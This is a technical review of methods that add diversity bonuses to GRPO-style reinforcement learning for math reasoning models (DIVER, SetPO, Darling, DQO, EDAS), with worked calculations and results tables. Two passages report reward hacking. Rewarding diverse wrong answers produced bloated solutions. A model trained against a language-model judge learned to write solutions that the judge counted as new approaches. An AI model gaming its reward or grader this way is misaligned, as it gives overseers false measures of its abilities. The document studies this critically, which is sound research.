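A cleaner experiment would need only a small change to Hu and colleagues' filter. Suppose a model generates 16 rollouts and eight are correct. There are 4,900 ways to choose four correct and four incorrect ones, and every choice gives σ = 0.5 and the same advantages. One run could train on the choice with the most varied texts, another on the least varied, and a third on a random choice. Any difference between the resulting models would have to come from the content of the rollouts. Selecting for variety separately among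 the correct and the incorrect solutions would also test the prediction, from the geometry of the update, that differences between correct and incorrect solutions strengthen the signal while differences within either set mostly add noise.

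## Experiments that reward the model for diversity

Some methods change the scores themselves, so that a rollout scores higher when it differs from the others in its group. Filters, varied openings and uneven allocation change only which rollouts the model learns from. Scoring for diversity directly trains the model to keep producing varied solutions, but it also reinforces whatever the measure counts as variety, which may be only new wording.

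### How a bonus enters the reward

DIVER, the training method that Hu and colleagues built on their textual and equational diversity measures, adds its bonus to the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. If d is a rollout's diversity, then

reward of a correct rollout = 1 + 0.1 × min(d, 0.65)

and an incorrect rollout gets 0 as usual. The bonus can't exceed 0.065. Hu and colleagues also lower the weight of 0.1 as training goes on, because they want exploration early and reliability later.

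A bonus of this size hardly matters in a mixed group. Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct, with diversities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their rewards are 1.04, 1.05 and 1.06, and their advantages are +1.27, +1.29 and +1.31. Without the bonus, all three advantages would be +1.29.

### Eight correct rollouts and a tiny bonus

All-correct groups behave very differently. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and seven have a diversity of 0.50 while one has 0.54. Those seven then get a reward of 1.050 and the other gets 1.054.

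1. The mean reward is 1.0505.
2. The standard deviation σ is 0.0013.
3. The unusual rollout's advantage is 0.0035 / 0.0013 ≈ +2.65.
4. Each of the other seven gets −0.0005 / 0.0013 ≈ −0.38.

GRPO assigns these same advantages when one rollout is correct and seven are wrong. Without the diversity reward, this group of eight correct solutions would have given no training signal. It now produces a full-strength update that discourages seven of them because they resemble one another slightly more than they resemble the eighth.

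In all-correct groups, the weight of the bonus doesn't affect the advantages, because halving it halves both the gaps between the rewards and σ. Lowering the weight during training shrinks the bonus's effect in mixed groups, where it was already weak, but leaves it at full strength in all-correct groups until the weight is almost exactly zero. This may be why Hu and colleagues found that accuracy changed little when they varied the weight.

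The cap of 0.65 limits the effect. If all eight rollouts have a diversity above the cap, they all earn a bonus of 0.065 and the group gives no training signal. That could happen often with the textual measure, because the finished DIVER model's solutions had an average textual diversity of 0.70. If seven rollouts reach the cap and one falls below it, that one gets a normalized advantage of −2.65. In such groups the bonus mainly penalizes a correct solution for being too similar to the others.

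Other methods avoid the division or come after it:

| Method | Where diversity enters | Wrong rollouts | Effect on an all-correct group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER | added to the reward, before division by σ | no bonus | full-size advantages |
| SetPO | added to the advantage, after division by σ | same bonus rule as correct ones | very small advantages |
| Darling | multiplies the reward, with no division by σ | reward stays 0 | moderate advantages |
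| EDAS | rescales the advantages of wrong rollouts | the only ones it changes | none |

SetPO, by Li and colleagues, adds its leave-one-out credit to the advantage with a weight of 0.05 when it runs on top of GRPO. Even in the extreme case where one rollout of six has nothing in common with five identical ones, that rollout's credit is 0.203, which gives a bonus of about 0.01. The smallest advantage in a mixed group of six is 0.45 in absolute value. The bonus therefore changes the advantages in a mixed group only slightly, and an all-correct group still provides almost no training signal.

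### Why wrong rollouts usually get no bonus

If every rollout could earn the diversity bonus, the most unusual solution in a group would get a large positive advantage even when every answer in the group was wrong. The model would then learn to produce unusual wrong solutions. Diverse solutions are also much easier to produce than correct ones, especially on hard problems.

Hu and colleagues tested this by giving the bonus to only correct rollouts, only wrong rollouts, or all rollouts. When wrong rollouts received it, test accuracy fell sharply and solutions became extremely long, since a longer text can differ more from the others. A length penalty stopped most of the growth but did not restore accuracy.

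SetPO gives its diversity credit to every rollout and reports no such collapse, probably because the credit has a small weight and is applied after the division. With a weight of 0.05, a group of all-wrong rollouts gets advantages of at most about 0.01.

DIVER gives its bonus only to correct solutions, so the bonus can't directly help with a problem the model has never solved. It has the most influence on problems the model already solves every time, where accuracy can't rise any further. It might still help with unsolved problems indirectly. Song and colleagues found that a model's loss of variety on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones, so keeping solutions varied on easy problems could preserve some variety on hard ones.

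### Whether the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

An added reward can change what counts as the best behaviour. Hu and colleagues claim that theirs does not, and offer a proof. They treat writing a solution as a sequence of steps, one per token, and define the bonus at each step as the change in diversity:

bonus at step t = γ × d(text after the step) − d(text before the step)

Here γ is a discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding rewards of this form, which are differences in a "potential", does not change which policies are best. DIVER uses diversity as the potential.

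Summing the step rewards over a whole solution cancels the intermediate terms and leaves only the first and last. The diversity of the question alone is zero, so the total is the diversity of the finished solution multiplied by a power of γ. Hu and colleagues count this as a strength because they never have to compute the diversity of an unfinished solution.

But the cancellation also shows why the claim fails. The 1999 result requires the potential to be zero once the episode has ended. Otherwise the total bonus depends on where the episode ends, so some endings earn more than others. The proof for DIVER relates the value of each text to the value of the next one, and it wrongly applies the same relation at the last token. No reward follows the last token, so the value of the finished text has to be 0, but the proof requires it to be minus the weighted diversity.

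For example, suppose a model can solve a problem by a common method with a diversity of 0.2 or a rare one with a diversity of 0.6, and both always work. Without the bonus, the two methods are equally good. With it, the common method gets a reward of 1.02 and the rare one 1.06, so policies that use the common method are no longer optimal.

The bonus can also change which method earns more reward when the methods differ in accuracy. If the model gets the common method right 95% of the time and the rare one 94% of the time, the expected rewards are 0.95 × 1.02 = 0.969 and 0.94 × 1.06 = 0.996, so the less accurate method earns more. With a weight of 0.1, this can lower accuracy by only a few points, so the cap and the small weight protect accuracy much better than the theorem does.

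The theorem also assumes that a text's diversity is fixed, but a rollout's diversity depends on the other rollouts in its group and changes as the model changes. It further assumes a constant weight and a bonus for all texts, while DIVER lowers the weight and gives the bonus only to correct answers.

If the bonus satisfied the 1999 condition, it would have no effect in GRPO, because every rollout would receive the same total bonus and subtracting the group mean would remove it. The method can only work by rewarding some correct solutions more than others.

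### Results of the semantic bonuses

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DIVER with both measures averaged 43.1% over six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with a looser clipping limit. The textual measure alone gave 42.3% and the equational one 43.0%. On three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average rose from 55.2% to 58.8%. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found gains of 1.5 to 1.7 points on mathematics.

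The gains were somewhat larger with many attempts. Pass@32 on the mathematics tests averaged 70.5% for DIVER and 67.6% for GRPO. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, DIVER solved 26, the model before training 24 and GRPO 23, so the differences are only one to three problems.

Measuring diversity over only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of each solution gave worse results than measuring it over the whole text. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding about shared scaffolding, since solutions to the same problem tend to begin alike.

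Li and colleagues trained two models on grade-school problems with six rollouts each and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, averaging over five random seeds:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | with SetPO | 1.5 billion parameters | with SetPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2 | 52.8 | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| GSPO (a variant that clips whole solutions, not tokens) | 48.4 | 51.1 | 43.2 | 45.2 |
| DAPO | 51.7 | 53.8 | 44.7 | 46.7 |

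SetPO helped in all six comparisons, with the largest gains when it was added to plain GRPO. It increased computing time by less than 10%. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it raised AIME accuracy by almost 5 points.

It is hard to see how the bonus could add 5.6 points. With GRPO, it changes an advantage by at most 0.01, and the typical change is probably closer to 0.001 because solutions to the same grade-school problem are so alike. The proofs in the paper don't explain the gains, because they concern the ranking of the credits and not their effect on training.

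*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), introduces Darling, which uses a classifier trained on human judgments to classify whether two responses mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of other responses in its group that the classifier labels as different from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun on "bug" and the other two are unrelated, the two similar jokes score 2/3 each and the other two score 1.

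Darling then multiplies the reward by the diversity, so a wrong answer still gets zero reward. It doesn't divide by σ, because doing so amplifies noise when rewards are finely graded. If all eight rollouts are correct and fall into groups of six and two, each rollout in the larger group gets a reward of 2/7 and an advantage of −0.14, while each in the smaller group gets a reward of 6/7 and an advantage of +0.43. These advantages are smaller than a full-size GRPO advantage but still substantial.

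Multiplying the correctness reward by diversity can also weaken the signal about correctness. Suppose seven rollouts give the same correct solution and the eighth is wrong and different. Each correct rollout differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward is 1/7. The wrong rollout's advantage is −0.125, instead of −0.875 without the diversity factor. The method gives little reward for a solution the model has already settled on, even if the model has not fully learned the problem.

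Its clearest successes are in open-ended writing. The table shows win rates against a reference model on general instructions and the average number of distinct responses on a novelty test.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| after GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| after Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| after GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
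| after Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

GRPO made the smaller model much more repetitive, while Darling avoided this and also produced better responses. In one example, the user asked for a single suggestion of where to buy a leather wallet and said no reasoning was needed. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it named three different shops in four attempts, but added several lines of justification each time.

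The Darling paper also reports higher Pass@1 and Pass@k on competition mathematics. Diversity is more valuable in writing, though, because two different jokes are both useful to a reader, while a second correct solution to a math problem is useful only if producing it makes the model more likely to solve other problems.

DQO (2026) scores the group as a whole. As Lee and colleagues describe it, it takes the table of similarities between all the rollouts' embeddings and rewards the logarithm of the table's determinant. For two texts with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0.098 when c is 0.95 and 0.020 when c is 0.99. The determinant of a larger group is close to zero as soon as any two texts in it are nearly identical, so the method strongly discourages duplicates. (It adds a small constant to the table, since the logarithm of zero isn't defined.)

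In Lee and colleagues' own runs, DQO was less accurate than GRPO. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-3B, DQO scored 25.8% on OlympiadBench and GRPO scored 28.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, DQO scored 31.9% and GRPO scored 37.1%.

### Bonuses for unusual answers

Outcome bonuses depend only on the final answer. Song and colleagues proposed two. Historical exploration counts how often the model has given each answer to a question during training and gives rarer answers a larger bonus. In the classic form of such a bonus, an answer seen N times gets 1/√N, so a new answer gets 1 and one seen 100 times gets 0.1. Batch exploration penalises answers repeated within the current group. Song and colleagues report that both methods slowed the loss of answer diversity while roughly preserving accuracy.

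These bonuses act on a different set of problems from DIVER's. All correct rollouts share an answer, so every rollout in an all-correct group gets the same bonus, and the group provides no training signal. In an all-wrong group, the answers usually differ, and a rare wrong answer gets a larger bonus than a common one. The model therefore gets a signal from problems it has never solved, but that signal only pushes it toward different answers, without any information about which are better.

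EDAS, the method that Liu and colleagues built on error diversity, leaves those groups alone. It changes only the penalties of wrong rollouts in groups that already produce an update, in one of two ways:

- If the wrong rollouts gave different answers, each one's advantage shifts by 0.4 × S × T. S is the average size of the wrong rollouts' advantages, and T is the score based on how rare the answer is.
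- If they all gave the same wrong answer, each one's penalty grows by 20%.

In the circle group, the eight rollouts answer 50, 50, 50, 9, 9, 9, 41 and 0, and each wrong rollout starts with an advantage of −0.77. The score T is −0.27 for the three rollouts that answered 9 and +0.41 for the two that answered 41 and 0, so their advantages become −0.86 and −0.65 respectively. The total penalty is unchanged. If all five wrong rollouts had answered 9, each would get an advantage of −0.93.

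Liu and colleagues limit each change to half of the original advantage, so that a wrong rollout never gets a positive advantage. With right-or-wrong rewards, changes never reach this limit, because all the wrong rollouts in a group start with the same advantage and the formula can change it by at most 40%. If every rollout in a group is wrong, their advantages are all zero, so S is zero and EDAS changes nothing.

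| Model | Untrained | DAPO | DAPO with EDAS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.63 | 47.82 | 54.11 | +6.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.68 | 51.84 | 53.73 | +1.89 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.93 | 27.14 | 37.02 | +9.88 |

These figures are averages over seven mathematics tests. With GRPO instead of DAPO, the gain on Qwen3-8B was only 1.60 points. On programming tasks, EDAS raised the average over four tests from 54.2% to 55.6%, and most of that gain came from Codeforces.

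The 6.29-point gain probably overstates the effect of EDAS. The two instruction-trained models started level, but DAPO brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 51.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model to 47.8%. With EDAS, both ended near 54%. If the larger model had also reached 51.8% with DAPO, the gain would have been about 2.3 points. Liu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so the larger model's low DAPO score may well be due to chance.

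Models trained with EDAS solved more hard problems than models trained with DAPO. Of the 64 problems that the untrained Qwen3-8B never solved, the EDAS model solved 30 at least once and the DAPO model solved 22. EDAS solved ten that DAPO missed, and DAPO solved two that EDAS missed. EDAS also solved more with Qwen3-4B-Base (31 versus 18 out of 90) and Qwen3-4B (24 versus 22 out of 54). Liu and colleagues suggest that the base model gains most because it is the most prone to repeating one mistake.

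EDAS also made the wrong answers more varied, as intended. On average, 144 of the 256 groups per step contained at least two different wrong answers, compared with 90 under DAPO. Higher accuracy can't explain the increase, since it would make such groups rarer.

### Whether the model gained new approaches

Lee and colleagues asked whether models trained with semantic bonuses solve problems in more ways. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH training set for 100 steps, using GRPO, DQO and the two versions of DIVER, and measured accuracy on OlympiadBench.

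Coverage measures variety as the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. Each model produced 64 solutions per problem, and GPT-5.2, which had been checked against human labels, sorted the correct ones by approach. If nᵢ of the M correct solutions use approach i, the chance that a random 16 include none of them is C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16), where C counts the ways to choose. Coverage is the sum, over all approaches, of one minus this chance. If all 64 solutions are correct, an approach used in one of them adds 0.25, and an approach used in half of them adds almost exactly 1.

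In the first run with the 3-billion-parameter model, DIVER's text bonus raised accuracy from GRPO's 27.81% to 28.22%, while coverage fell from 1.79 to 1.52. The untrained model's coverage was 2.30. Lee and colleagues then repeated the training with three seeds, and the fall relative to GRPO shrank to within the variation between runs:

| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, three runs | Coverage, three runs | Coverage by a second judge, first run |
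|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2 | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| GRPO | 28.4 | 1.71 ± 0.09 | 1.79 |
| DQO | 25.8 | 1.69 ± 0.14 | 1.77 |
| DIVER, text | 28.8 | 1.61 ± 0.09 | 1.76 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3 | 1.75 ± 0.12 | 1.71 |

With Claude Sonnet 5 as the second judge, there was almost no difference between GRPO and the text bonus even in the first run, so the evidence doesn't show that the bonuses reduce the number of approaches compared with GRPO. They do fail to preserve the untrained model's variety, which was their purpose. With the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage was 1.96 before training, 1.76 after GRPO, and between 1.51 and 1.57 after the three diversity methods, but these are single runs.

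Longer training didn't help. After 200 steps, coverage was 1.45 for both GRPO and the text bonus. DQO kept more coverage, at 1.59, but its accuracy had stopped improving.

These figures come from 150 problems that every version of the 3-billion-parameter model solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts. They are weak evidence about hard problems, where a bonus might matter more. The problems also come from the same public set as the training problems, so the models may have trained on some of them.

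### Where the extra diversity came from

DIVER did maintain the textual and equational diversity that it rewards. To find out what that diversity consisted of, Lee and colleagues split textual diversity into two parts:

textual diversity = α × (average distance within an approach) + (1 − α) × (average distance across approaches)

where α is the share of pairs that use the same approach. A rise can then come from greater distances within an approach, greater distances across approaches, or more cross-approach pairs. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain came from pairs using the same approach. The model was writing the same methods in more varied ways.

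That percentage is partly expected, because most pairs of solutions use the same approach to begin with. If 14 of 16 solutions use one approach and two use another, 77% of the pairs are within an approach, so a uniform rise in distance would put 77% of the gain there too. More importantly, only the remaining fifth of the gain could have come from new approaches.

Lee and colleagues got cleaner evidence from the equations by comparing sets of four solutions that all used one approach with sets that had two solutions from each of two approaches. Equational diversity rose sharply in the one-approach sets and stayed roughly level in the two-approach sets. The mix of approaches is fixed within each kind of set, so a change in the mix can't account for the rise.

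Li and colleagues tested SetPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The number of problems with at least two different correct expressions rose from 351 to 415, and the average number of expressions on those problems rose from 2.3 to 3.5. In one case, the model found seven ways to make 63 from 54, 24, 21 and 3. Three are versions of 54 + (24 − 21) × 3, and the other four add 54/3, 24 and 21 in different orders, so the seven count as only two approaches under Lee and colleagues' definition.

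Another of their examples is a number-theory problem that the model solved in two ways, one by manipulating an equation and the other by listing perfect squares. Both solutions set up the problem and then state the correct answer, 211, without the search that would produce it. A grader that checks only the final answer gives both full marks, and any diversity bonus would then reward the difference between two incomplete solutions.

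### A language model as the source of the reward

If surface measures miss the approach, one remedy is to reward the approach directly. Lee and colleagues tried this with a 35-billion-parameter open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge, since calling GPT-5.2 throughout training would have cost too much. At each step the judge sorts a problem's correct rollouts by approach, and each rollout earns a bonus that falls with n, the number of rollouts sharing its approach. They tried three formulas:

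- 1/√n
- √(3/(n + 2)), a gentler version for small groups
- 1/n

With a bonus of 1/n, a group's total bonus equals the number of approaches, however unevenly the rollouts are divided among them. With 1/√n, the total is larger when the same number of approaches is split more evenly. Eight rollouts earn a total of 4.0 if they are split four and four between two approaches, 3.9 if they are split six and two, and 2.8 if they all use the same approach.

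They put each bonus into DIVER's framework and trained Qwen2.5-3B. Then they measured coverage with the training judge and with GPT-5.2, which had played no part in training:

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage, GPT-5.2 | Coverage, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2 | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO, no bonus | 27.8 | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| 1/√n | 29.7 | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| √(3/(n + 2)) | 29.4 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
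| 1/n | 29.5 | 1.49 | 1.71 |

With the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell 38% from the untrained model when measured with GPT-5.2 as the judge, but only 18% when measured with the training judge. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the training judge in both models that never trained on the bonus, and fewer in all three that did. This reversal appeared within the first few steps of training. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that the training judge would count as different approaches.

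The bonus did little to increase diversity, even as measured by the training judge. Two of the three formulas left coverage within 0.05 of GRPO's, and only the gentler one raised it noticeably. The division by σ may be part of the reason. If eight correct rollouts all use the same approach and the judge mistakenly labels one as different, that rollout gets a higher reward than the others, and the division gives it an advantage of +2.65. Such groups would be common in this training, so the model would often learn from the judge's errors. The experiment uses only one size of model, and a stronger judge or a method without the division might do better.

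### What a gain in accuracy shows

In the judge experiment, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 1.9 points while the number of approaches fell well below GRPO's. Higher accuracy after training with a diversity bonus therefore doesn't show that the model reasons in more ways, and something else in the bonus must be helping.

One possible explanation for the accuracy gain is the extra signal from groups in which every rollout is correct. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, while DIVER's framework gives them full-strength updates that favour the correct solution least like the rest. This could keep the model from settling on a single phrasing, even if its solution method stays the same. A control run could give correct rollouts random bonuses of the same size. If accuracy rose as much, the gain would come from breaking ties, and the measure of diversity would be irrelevant. Neither Hu and colleagues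 nor Lee and colleagues report such a run.

Hu and colleagues' comparison of four training methods also fits badly with the idea that more diversity means more accuracy:

| Method | Textual diversity | Equational diversity | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with looser clipping | 0.81 | 0.58 | 40.7 | 57.4 |
| DIVER | 0.70 | 0.48 | 43.1 | 60.8 |
| Entropy bonus on tokens | 0.55 | 0.29 | 41.8 | 58.0 |
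| Training on Pass@k | 0.44 | 0.20 | 41.5 | 56.3 |

The method with the most varied solutions had the lowest Pass@1, and DIVER, which rewards variety, produced less of it than ordinary GRPO. Hu and colleagues say that GRPO's diversity came with a rise in randomness late in training, and that its exploration was wide but unproductive. They may be right, but that would mean only some kinds of diversity are useful, and neither of their measures distinguishes those kinds from the rest.

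The DIVER paper offers two arguments that its measures detect more than wording. First, the four methods come out in the same order by textual diversity, equational diversity and embedding similarity. But embeddings are a weak guide to the approach a solution takes, so this agreement is only weak evidence. Second, a language model ranked solutions for completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, and put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. This is evidence that individual solutions are better written or better reasoned, not that they use a wider range of approaches.

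Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate, from 1 to 5, how varied the strategies were in 16 solutions to each AIME problem, ignoring changes of notation. The models trained with SetPO received higher ratings than the baselines. This is the most direct evidence against Lee and colleagues' result, and it comes from harder problems. However, the ratings cover wrong solutions as well as correct ones, and Li and colleagues do not report checking them against human judgment.

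This objection applies less directly to EDAS, which aims to vary the model's errors rather than its correct solutions. On the harder tests, its Pass@k lead over DAPO grew with k, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model had more distinct routes to an answer. But a model can also improve its Pass@32 score by raising the success rate of a single method from 1% to 5%, so counting its approaches would be a better test.

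### Teaching several approaches by example

Lee and colleagues also tried teaching variety without a reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on responses that each contained three correct solutions to the same problem. In one version the three solutions used different approaches, and in the other they used one approach in three formats (numbered steps, compact equations and a detailed explanation). The two models were about equally accurate when asked for a single solution (69.0% and 68.3%).

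When asked for three solutions to each OlympiadBench problem, the model trained on different approaches got an average of 67.6% of its solutions right, compared with 55.5% for the other model. Part of that gap may only reflect the difficulty of answering correctly in very compact form. The share of problems with at least one correct solution is a fairer comparison, and it was 69.8% against 65.8%. On 60 AIME problems, the other model was ahead by one.

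The benefit depended on whether the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On problems it could solve with at least three distinct approaches when told to follow them, the gain was 11.7 points. On 30 problems where the alternative approaches worked for a stronger model but not for this one, the gain was 3.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero.
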